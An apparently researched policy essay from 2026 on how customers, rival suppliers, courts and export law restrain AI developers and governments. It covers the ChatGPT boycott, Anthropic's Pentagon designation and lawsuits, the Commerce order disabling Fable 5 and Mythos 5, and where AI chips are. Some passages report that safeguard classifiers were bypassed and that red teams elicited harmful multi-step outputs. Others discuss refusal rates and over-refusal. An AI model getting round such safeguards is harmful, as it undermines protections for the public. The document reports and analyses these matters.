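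Ordinary competition had taken far more market share from ChatGPT than the boycott did. ChatGPT's share of the American mobile market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, as The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* points out. Nolan (2026) described this trend in *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*, three weeks before the Pentagon agreement. By June, four months after the agreement, Claude was the main assistant of 7% of the users in Zou's survey. Zou has no earlier survey for comparison, so it is unclear how many of them came to Claude in February.

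### Did the boycott change the contract?

The contract did change quickly. The first version, published in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". On 2 March OpenAI announced additional wording, under which its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The new text also covers personal data that the government buys. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) explains that the earlier wording mentioned only private information, so the Pentagon could have used the system on location records, browsing histories and financial details from data brokers. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

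Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked the Pentagon to reopen the text. He told his staff that the rushed announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He did so after three days, too early for anyone to know how many users would stay away, so if users influenced him, it was mainly because he feared what they might do next.

OpenAI employees also questioned the deal in public, The Decoder reports, and Altman addressed his explanation to them before he posted it for everyone else. A company could recover more easily from losing 2% of its American users for a week than from losing 2% of its best researchers. Critics questioned whether the deal would protect civil liberties, and Altman tried to answer thousands of questions about it on X, as Axios reports. The boycott probably added to the pressure, but the evidence doesn't separate its effect from that of the employees and critics.

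The concession was also limited. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, noted that Altman mentioned no change to the terms on autonomous weapons, the other half of the dispute. The parties had not formally signed the new wording when Axios reported it. A Pentagon official said the change showed that the dispute had never been about mass surveillance. The Pentagon gave up little if it had no plans for such surveillance, and even if it did, the word "intentionally" leaves room for it to collect information about Americans while looking for something else. EFF, a digital rights group, called terms such as "unconstrained" weasel words because they let a government commit to a limit in principle without restricting what it does.

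Still, the episode is an exception to the rule that customers leave only over harm to themselves. The customers who left objected to what somebody else might do to other people with the same technology. OpenAI had not raised their prices or read their chats.

### When the supplier leaves first

Business customers stand to lose more from switching, but they also have more bargaining power. Cursor, a program for writing software with AI, lets programmers choose among models from several developers. SpaceX, which makes the Grok models and so competes with OpenAI, bought Cursor in 2026. On 28 August OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the date.

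In this case, the supplier, OpenAI, was threatening to leave, and Cursor's ability to switch suppliers could not deter it. OpenAI sells its own coding tool, Codex, and some programmers who want OpenAI's models will presumably move there from Cursor. OpenAI may therefore recover part of the revenue it gives up while weakening a competitor. In the citizen's game, a customer's ability to leave deters a harmful act only if the power holder values keeping the customer more than what it gains from the act. This condition no longer held once Cursor became part of a rival.

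It is hard to say whether this is an abuse of power. A company may reasonably not want to supply a competitor that could learn from its models' answers. Anthropic had done something similar in June 2025, when it cut most of Windsurf's access to Claude amid reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf, another coding tool. Cursor had eleven weeks' notice, while Windsurf's chief executive said he had less than five days. The programmers who depended on either product had done nothing to cause the dispute.

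Cursor was better prepared than most businesses would be, because it already worked with several developers. To switch, a bank that has built its complaints system around one model has to rewrite its instructions for another, retest thousands of past cases and find out where the new model makes different mistakes. It can reduce this work by keeping a second model running on a small part of the caseload. A long notice period in the contract may be worth more to it than a discount. These precautions limit the damage if the supplier withdraws, but they don't make it behave better.

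### Running the model oneself

An open-weight model gives a firm some protection if its supplier leaves the market, because the firm keeps the copy it has downloaded. Several companies may also rent out the same model on their own machines. A customer who distrusts one of them can switch to another and keep the same model, which avoids most of the testing that a new model would require.

The value of this alternative depends partly on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they were about three months behind the best closed models on average. In September 2026 Xiaomi reported that its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Two closed models had led the index in early September with 53, and by the end of the month Claude Opus 5.5, also closed, had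 reached 58. That one release widened the gap between MiMo-V2.6-Pro and the leading model from about 7 points to about 12 within weeks.

Such a gap may hardly matter to a translator, but it could be decisive for a firm defending its network against attackers who use the latest models. An open-weight model therefore forces closed developers to treat customers with routine needs fairly well, but they can still demand more of customers who need the best models.

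In late 2025, Awan and colleagues found that people rated DeepSeek, whose models are open-weight, at 3.78 out of 5, the same as ChatGPT. Meta's open-weight Llama got 2.95. Only 40 people rated DeepSeek and 21 rated Llama, so these ratings are rough. Nearly all the DeepSeek users had free plans, and presumably most used the company's own app. If so, DeepSeek could read their conversations just as OpenAI could have. To get the independence that open weights offer, users must run the model themselves or choose a host they trust.

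The largest open-weight models aren't easy to run. They have around a trillion parameters, which at one byte each take up about a terabyte of memory, many times what an ordinary laptop has. A hospital could buy the necessary hardware, but a single user will more likely run a small model that is further behind the leading ones, or rent access to a large one from a host and trust the host with her data.

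### Secrets, shared habits and other people

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) revealed in September 2026 that the US military had wanted an AI tool with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept, which published the article, had to sue the government under the Freedom of Information Act to learn this. OpenAI replied that the phrase was not in the contract it signed (Direct Message News, *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract*, 2026). Before the lawsuit, users who would have left over such a term did not know the military had asked for it. If OpenAI is right, anyone who left because of the headline was reacting to a term that was not in the contract.

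Even fully informed users can't avoid a practice by switching if every developer follows it. Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on records of military work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. A user who objected only to domestic surveillance had a reason to prefer Claude in February, but one who wanted to avoid military AI altogether had no better option among these four. Users concerned about privacy face a similar problem. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), by Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford, examined six large American developers and found that all appeared to train on users' chats by default. Some let people opt out, which helps these users more than switching to a rival with the same default.

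What customers like may harm other people. Of the 170 complaints about chatbots that Awan and colleagues collected, 26 concerned refusals and excessive filtering, and Grok's users rated its content policy as their most important reason for choosing it. Many refusals are pointless, and a developer can learn something useful from losing customers over those. But a man who wants fake nude pictures of a colleague will also consider a refusal bad service.

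The people who left ChatGPT in February were trying to protect such outsiders. The wording they may have helped to win covers only "U.S. persons and nationals", so it does not protect a Kenyan in Nairobi whose location records the Pentagon buys from a data broker, even if he pays for ChatGPT.

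## Does rivalry among developers restrain the governments that buy from them?

The users who left ChatGPT in February 2026 were reacting to a dispute between the US government and Anthropic, one of its suppliers. Anthropic had tried to limit what the military could do with its model, while other developers wanted the same business. The dispute shows that rivalry among suppliers affects a powerful buyer differently from how it affects a translator with a monthly subscription.

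### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement. Judge Rita Lin set out this history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

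Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms. It couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do, so it might never have found out if officials had broken the terms. It also couldn't alter the model or shut it down once the department had it. The department gave the company a top-secret security clearance while both limits were in force.

In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on a new platform and told Anthropic to allow its use "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He objected to surveillance because he thought AI made kinds of it possible that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not have met his objection. For example, an agency might lawfully buy the location records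 of a million people and have a model read them all, which its staff could never do. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the second implies that the military needs a product that the first treats as too dangerous to use.

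Anthropic refused, and on the afternoon of 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave agencies such as the Department of War up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal designation followed in early March, under two statutes.

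### What the other developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. In May, Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* described Anthropic as unlike other model-makers in refusing the "all lawful use" standard. That implies that Google and Elon Musk's xAI, which also do military work, had accepted it. But a developer can accept the standard and still have further limits in the same contract. OpenAI claimed that its safeguards went further than Anthropic's, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026). Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, though he later apologised for the memo's tone.

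The published texts from OpenAI and Anthropic are fairly close on surveillance. On paper, OpenAI's amended clause is broader than Anthropic's limit because it covers more than mass surveillance, but it bars only intentional surveillance.

The texts differ more on weapons. Anthropic barred lethal autonomous warfare altogether. OpenAI's published terms bar its system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to these laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so the Pentagon couldn't loosen the limit later by rewriting its policy. Even on that reading, the Pentagon's existing policy sets the limit, whereas Anthropic wanted to set its own.

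The Pentagon accepted a surveillance clause from OpenAI that was close to the one Anthropic had wanted. The Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, was still exchanging drafts with Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, and wrote that "we are very close here". Either the substance of the surveillance limit was not the main obstacle to a deal with Anthropic, or the Pentagon became more flexible about it once OpenAI had agreed to "all lawful purposes" as the general rule.

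### How a second supplier weakens the first

A supplier can impose a limit on a buyer if the buyer would lose more by leaving than by accepting it. Let v be how much better the supplier's product is than the next best one, s the cost of switching, and x what the limit costs the buyer, all in the same unit. If the next supplier imposes no such limit, the buyer accepts the limit when

x < v + s.

Suppose v is 3, s is 8 and x is 6. The buyer accepts the limit, because leaving would cost it 11 and the limit costs it only 6. Then a rival gets its model approved for the same secure computers, which cuts the switching cost, s, to 1. The first supplier's product hasn't changed, but leaving now costs only 4, so the buyer leaves unless the supplier drops the limit.

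Anthropic was losing its advantage as a sole supplier. Bloomberg reported that until shortly before the designation, Anthropic provided the only AI system that could operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University expected its removal to be painful for everyone involved. The six-month transition spread the disruption over time, and the agreement with OpenAI gave the Pentagon another supplier.

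If every supplier insisted on the same limit, the buyer could not escape it by switching suppliers. But the buyer needs only one good supplier to give way. If each of four suppliers had an 80% chance of holding firm, and they decided independently, all four would hold firm only 41% of the time. In practice they don't decide independently. Each knows that it may lose the contract to another if it holds firm, which makes it less likely to do so. Pressure from employees at several companies at once could have the opposite effect.

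In terms of the game between citizen and state, the Pentagon was the party that could leave, but Anthropic didn't depend on it enough to give way. The agreement the Pentagon was threatening to end was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year. That was about half of one percent of Anthropic's annual revenue, which Bloomberg put at almost $20 billion.

### Changing supplier and punishing one

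A hospital that dislikes its caterer's terms can hire another caterer. It goes further if it also tells every doctor, cleaner and drug company it deals with not to use the caterer's restaurants. The caterer then loses customers who had no complaint about it, and other caterers learn that arguing with the hospital could lose them customers elsewhere.

Similarly, Hegseth announced on 27 February that the many businesses that both buy from Anthropic and sell to the military had to choose between the two. This put much more than half of one percent of Anthropic's revenue at risk. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The announcement thus made Anthropic more dependent on the government's goodwill than the Pentagon's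 purchases had.

The Defense Production Act would instead have taken away Anthropic's ability to refuse and to leave on its own terms, much as the tsars stopped peasants from moving to a better landlord.

The formal designation was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Amodei told customers that the statute he knew the government was using did not affect business unrelated to Pentagon contracts, and Microsoft decided it could keep working with Anthropic on non-defence projects. But Palantir had to remove Claude from its work on Maven, a system the military was using in its campaign in Iran.

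When a government restricts what its contractors use, it is hard to tell whether it is choosing a product or punishing the developer. A government that buys a missile can reasonably decide what software goes into it. But the contracting rules forbid using a banned product "as part of the performance of the contract", and it is unclear whether that covers the accounting software in the missile maker's office. Some contractors may drop Anthropic altogether to be safe, so even an order about the government's own purchases can affect business outside them.

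### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because each statute had its own route to review. In California, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures later that month and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech, and had denied it a hearing before imposing the penalty. She also held that the designation went beyond section 3252 of the US law on the armed forces, a provision that concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary".

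The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, which Michael wrote after the announcements of 27 February. The memo described a risk that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during military operations. The government later gave up the claim that Anthropic had access to Claude once it was in use, and conceded that the model was no riskier than any other AI whose workings are opaque. The remaining reason was distrust of Anthropic, which the memo based partly on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin thought that officials who really feared sabotage would not have kept negotiating a contract or discussed working together on Anthropic's new model, Mythos.

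Her order doesn't force the Pentagon to buy anything. It removed the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic but left the department free to choose another provider by lawful means, as National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) explains. This is close to the distinction between changing suppliers and punishing one.

The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reviewed the other designation, which rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In April the court refused to suspend it, citing the risk of judges managing military procurement during a war, and on 25 September the court upheld the designation by 2 votes to 1. The act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training restrictions into a model counts as manipulating it. He accepted that Lin had reasonably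 found no bad motive, but said this statute didn't require the government to show one.

Katsas argued that Anthropic was willing and able to enforce its contractual limits through training, so a defence system that relied on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). Part of the evidence for this was weak. The opinion cited tasks that Claude had refused for government users, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved those problems. Lin had also found that one such set of refusals, at a public health agency, involved the ordinary commercial model rather than the government version.

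Katsas made a better argument at the hearing in May, which was that the military will soon need a newer model and Anthropic will have trained that one too. The military tests each new model before using it, but tests may miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances. They may also miss one in a model from OpenAI or Google, though those companies had at least agreed to the terms the Pentagon wanted.

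The two statutes differ enough that both courts could be right about them. The courts disagree more directly about retaliation. Katsas found no causal connection between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion, because the Pentagon had tolerated years of such advocacy and kept negotiating after Amodei published his views. Lin saw the continued negotiations as a sign that the security fear wasn't genuine.

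Both inferences are plausible, because the Pentagon may have had more than one motive. Anthropic's refusal of a contract term explains why the Pentagon wanted a different supplier, but not why a company that sells boots to the army should be forbidden to use Claude for its payroll. That part of Hegseth's announcement is the strongest evidence of punishment.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, argued that the ruling gives contractors a choice in later negotiations: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". A summary of the decision in the National Law Review points out that any software company able to cut off a customer for not paying could fit the majority's definition. If so, the government can threaten nearly every technology supplier with designation, in addition to using its ordinary bargaining power.

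Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the judges had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending then, and the designation remained in force.

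### Who should decide what the military may do?

The government's best argument is that a vendor able to withhold critical technology or attach conditions to it creates a risk even if it means no harm. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argued this in court, along with the claim that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* summarises the brief). Suppose a ship's defences have to fire at incoming aircraft faster than a sailor could approve each shot. Under its terms, Anthropic would have decided whether Claude could run them, and the voters who pay for the ship could not remove the company's directors.

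Michael also said under oath that Anthropic's leaders had proposed that officials call the company in real time for permission to exceed a limit. Anthropic presumably meant to offer flexibility, but a commander under attack could hardly rely on such a call. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any other role in operational decisions.

Michael has not always described Anthropic's limits accurately. In a November television interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that the company barred battlefield management and weapons development. According to the California court, by the end of the negotiations Anthropic insisted only on its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

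Anthropic's case is stronger on surveillance. People whose movements the government analyses are not parties to the contract and may never learn of it, so they can't withdraw as a customer could, and they can't easily sue. A supplier can refuse before the harm occurs, even if those people never find out. Its refusal is a kind of blocking, in Madison's sense, by a company that is able to say no and has enough other income to afford it.

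But a refusal by one supplier protects these people only if the others refuse as well. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* calls the designation "a brazen abuse of power" but still argues that elected representatives should set such limits. If Congress barred the Pentagon from analysing purchased location records with AI, the ban would apply whichever developer supplied the model. Until Congress acts, the only limits beyond those in existing law are the ones companies set.

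### What restrained whom?

Competition among developers did little to restrain the government, because it gave the Pentagon other suppliers and so reduced Anthropic's power to impose conditions. That was good if the conditions would have interfered with necessary defence work, but harmful if they would have prevented abuse.

Other developers objected to the punishment, even though they stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. Tech Policy Press notes that OpenAI denounced the designation, and employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. A developer that wins a rival's contract still has reason to fear that it will be next, but OpenAI took the business anyway.

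The courts restrained the government most clearly. Lin's orders allowed Anthropic to continue its work for civilian agencies and allowed military suppliers to deal with Anthropic in their other business. The D.C. Circuit left the Pentagon's own exclusion of Anthropic in place.

The government's need for the product also softened its conduct. The military went on using Claude in Iran after the designation. In April, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos, which is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. According to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use the model. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment". Officials excluded Anthropic from work that others could do and cooperated with it where it had something they couldn't easily get elsewhere. This fits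 the formula, since a large v means the government loses more by leaving. It isn't a clean test, because finding software flaws for defence doesn't conflict with either of Anthropic's limits, so x may have been close to zero.

Public opinion had less visible effect on the Pentagon. New users moved to Claude, and former judges, retired officers and Catholic theologians filed briefs for Anthropic. But the department reaffirmed the designation in June, and Michael was still defending it in November. Public pressure may have had more effect on OpenAI's surveillance clause.

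Anthropic could keep refusing because it had many other customers. Bloomberg reported its value as $380 billion in March, and in September the D.C. Circuit cited reports of more than $900 billion as a reason to doubt that the label had ruined its reputation. A start-up with the Pentagon as its only customer could have brought the same lawsuits, but it would have needed enough money to survive the nearly six months before Lin's final judgment, and her order would not have made the Pentagon a customer again.

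## Can developers and compute holders leave a jurisdiction?

Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer, but it would have had to move abroad to escape the US government's authority. A frontier developer that moves may have to relocate its registration, staff, model weights (the trained parameters), chips, data centres and power supply. Companies that threaten to leave over an AI law seldom say which of these they would move. Some can be moved abroad in an afternoon and others can't be moved at all, and a state can often keep authority over a company through whatever stays behind.

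### Registration, staff and weights

A company can change its legal home by setting up a new parent company in Ireland, for example, with its shareholders' approval, but the same rules may still apply to it. American tax law still treats the new parent as American if the old shareholders own at least 80% of it and it does little business in its new home. American chip controls apply according to where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese developer can't avoid them by opening a subsidiary in Singapore. The old home state may also object to the move. The makers of Manus, an AI agent, moved their business from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the sale complied with Chinese export law.

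Researchers can take a job abroad if another country gives them a visa, though a whole laboratory moves only if most of its people are willing. A researcher's home country has little power over what they know, but it can restrict what they work on before they leave. Under the American "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's own country. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a control on a model's weights could therefore shut out some of the researchers a developer needs to fix the model.

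Weights are the easiest part to move. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which an ordinary one-gigabit connection can transfer in a little over two hours. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration never enforced it, and Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) reports that the government formally rescinded it, including the controls on weights, in November 2026. No general rule now stops an American developer from copying its weights to a friendly country. But the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect, as it did in June 2026.

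### The order against Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use it to find and fix flaws in important software.

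On Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Failure to comply would bring "prompt criminal and civil penalties", as quoted by Freifeld and Shepardson in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

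The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and its cloud provider, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) cites a report that Amazon's chief executive phoned the Treasury Secretary. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), later told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026).

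Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The department sends such "is-informed" letters fairly regularly to stop chip sales to particular buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), but it had never sent one that covered every foreigner.

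Lawyers also doubted that using a model over the internet is an export. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software doesn't count as an export, because the user never receives the software. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies the same reasoning to the deemed-export rule, which covers the "release" of technology. A user who reads the model's answers sees neither its weights nor its code.

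The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can send a model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice known as distillation. The Harvard essay argues that this is unconvincing because the rule exempts the machine-readable form of ordinary programs, even though engineers can, with effort, reconstruct the original code from it. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and an answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon might fit that definition. But the letter covered the models as a whole, which goes beyond the dangerous answers this theory covers.

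Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. A week later the department lifted the order.

### How dangerous was the flaw?

In his letter, Lutnick cited fear of foreign military intelligence as the reason. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, claimed that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw Fable 5. Some outside evidence supported the general worry. The head of red-teaming at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that attacks models to test their safeguards, wrote on 9 June that his team had got harmful answers from Fable 5 within hours. After two more days, the team could sometimes get the model to carry out several harmful steps in a row.

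Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) suggests that Amazon's discovery was minor. Amazon's method led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave other models the same task, every model it tested could produce that demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7, which a US order cannot withdraw. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom it showed the research, reached a similar conclusion. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, reports that the supposed attack amounted to asking the model to "fix this code", which network defenders do every day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the order.

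The two sides also disagree about what happened before the letter. Anthropic says the government gave it a 90-minute ultimatum with no technical details. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter and said the law did not require them to. Four House members, two from each party, asked the department for its evidence, whether other models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

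The order looks more like haste than revenge against Anthropic. The complaint came from one of Anthropic's own investors, OpenAI had to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 in the same month because of government concerns, and the department relented once there was a technical fix. Other facts suggest an abuse of power. The administration was already in court with Anthropic over the Pentagon's blacklist, it reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models, and Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. A company on better terms with the administration might also have been given more than 90 minutes.

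The order ended in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign staff, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Anthropic also promised the government more access to important new models before release, quick reports of serious bypasses, and computing capacity for joint research.

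Moving its weights abroad would not have helped Anthropic in this dispute. The letter covered re-exports as well as exports, so Anthropic would have needed a licence both to copy the weights to a data centre in Ireland and to serve foreign customers from there. A developer that wants to escape such an order has to leave before the order is issued, when it may have no reason to go. Foreign customers, unlike Anthropic, were free to switch to suppliers in other countries, and Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry.

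### What users and allied governments did

Business customers could switch to another model the same evening. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised them to find every program that called Fable 5, including those set to adopt the newest model automatically, and to send the requests elsewhere, such as to Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Gartner (2026) judged the immediate damage limited because Fable 5 had been live for only three days. Some users had already built on it, however, and the British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies in his country had lost access overnight.

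Switching to Opus 4.8 or an OpenAI model protected customers against this order, but the same department could restrict those models with another letter. Only a model outside American control would protect customers against that. Kilo, which sells access to many models, claimed in *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos* that the Chinese open-weight model MiniMax M3 had become one of the most popular among its users since the shutdown. In broader spending data from the payments company Ramp, reported by Fortune (2026), the share of AI-buying businesses that pay for platforms serving open-weight and Chinese models rose slowly, from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July. Nothing in the figures ties the rise to the June shutdown, and it may partly reflect the much lower price of these models.

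Allied governments complained first. The European Commission's spokesman said such measures should not discriminate against partners, and President Macron used that week's G7 summit to look for a way to get the models to "trusted partners" (Bloomberg, *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models*, 2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada would be doing something wrong if it didn't "build out and diversify" (Fortune, 2026).

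France went further. Bergen and Nussbaum report in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies* that four days after the order, the French prime minister announced a tool for the civil service based on models from Mistral, a Paris developer. He also said a French firm would replace the American company Palantir at the domestic intelligence agency. Palantir responded that its contract, renewed in late 2025, remained fully in effect. A government can hardly choose a supplier for its civil service in four days, so France probably already had these plans and used the order as an opportunity to announce them.

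The European Union's position changed less. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency had negotiated access to Mythos 5 in early June, shortly before the order. On 1 July the Commission was hoping to resume those talks and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The week before, while the ban on Fable 5 was still in force, the EU and several European governments had joined Pax Silica, an American-led pact on AI supply chains. The EU could switch to another American company for the most capable models, but it could not get them from another country, except perhaps China.

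The executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to voluntarily show the government their most capable models before release. Kessler told Congress that, after the affair, companies know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part.

### Where the chips are

A developer that moved its weights abroad would need chips there to run them. Epoch AI estimates that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity in large clusters and China had 15%. The Carnegie Endowment calculates that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one cluster that Amazon built for Anthropic.

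That leaves roughly 10% for every country other than the United States and China. OpenAI alone was using 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The two estimates have different dates and count capacity in different ways, but together they suggest that OpenAI could not have moved all its work from the United States to countries other than China, even if it had used all of those countries' capacity.

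Ownership is also concentrated, and American companies own much of the capacity abroad. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It also found that Google owns the most, because of the chips it designs, called TPUs. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which draws on the same database, puts China's share by ownership at about 11%, measured by electrical power. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses Chinese chips, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee (Epoch AI's *AI data centers*).

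### Permission to move a chip

A server rack fits in a cargo plane, but export licensing restricts where it can go. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) describes American rules that, until late 2026, required a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries or to supply them to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company was. Chinese developers could avoid the requirement by renting time on chips in a data centre in, for example, Malaysia, because no chip would change hands.

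A new rule narrowed that route from 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the centre gives companies from China and certain other countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Frontier developers train on clusters a hundred times that size. The rule can also cover chips that are already installed. The owner of a data centre in Johor, for example, has to ask the US government before taking on a large Chinese tenant, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Centres that already serve such tenants had 90 days to get a licence.

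The rule also requires a licence to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. An American developer can therefore put chips in Singapore without a licence, as long as its supplier reports the shipments every month. If the developer moved its headquarters to Singapore, it would lose the exemption and need an American licence for each new shipment to its own data centre.

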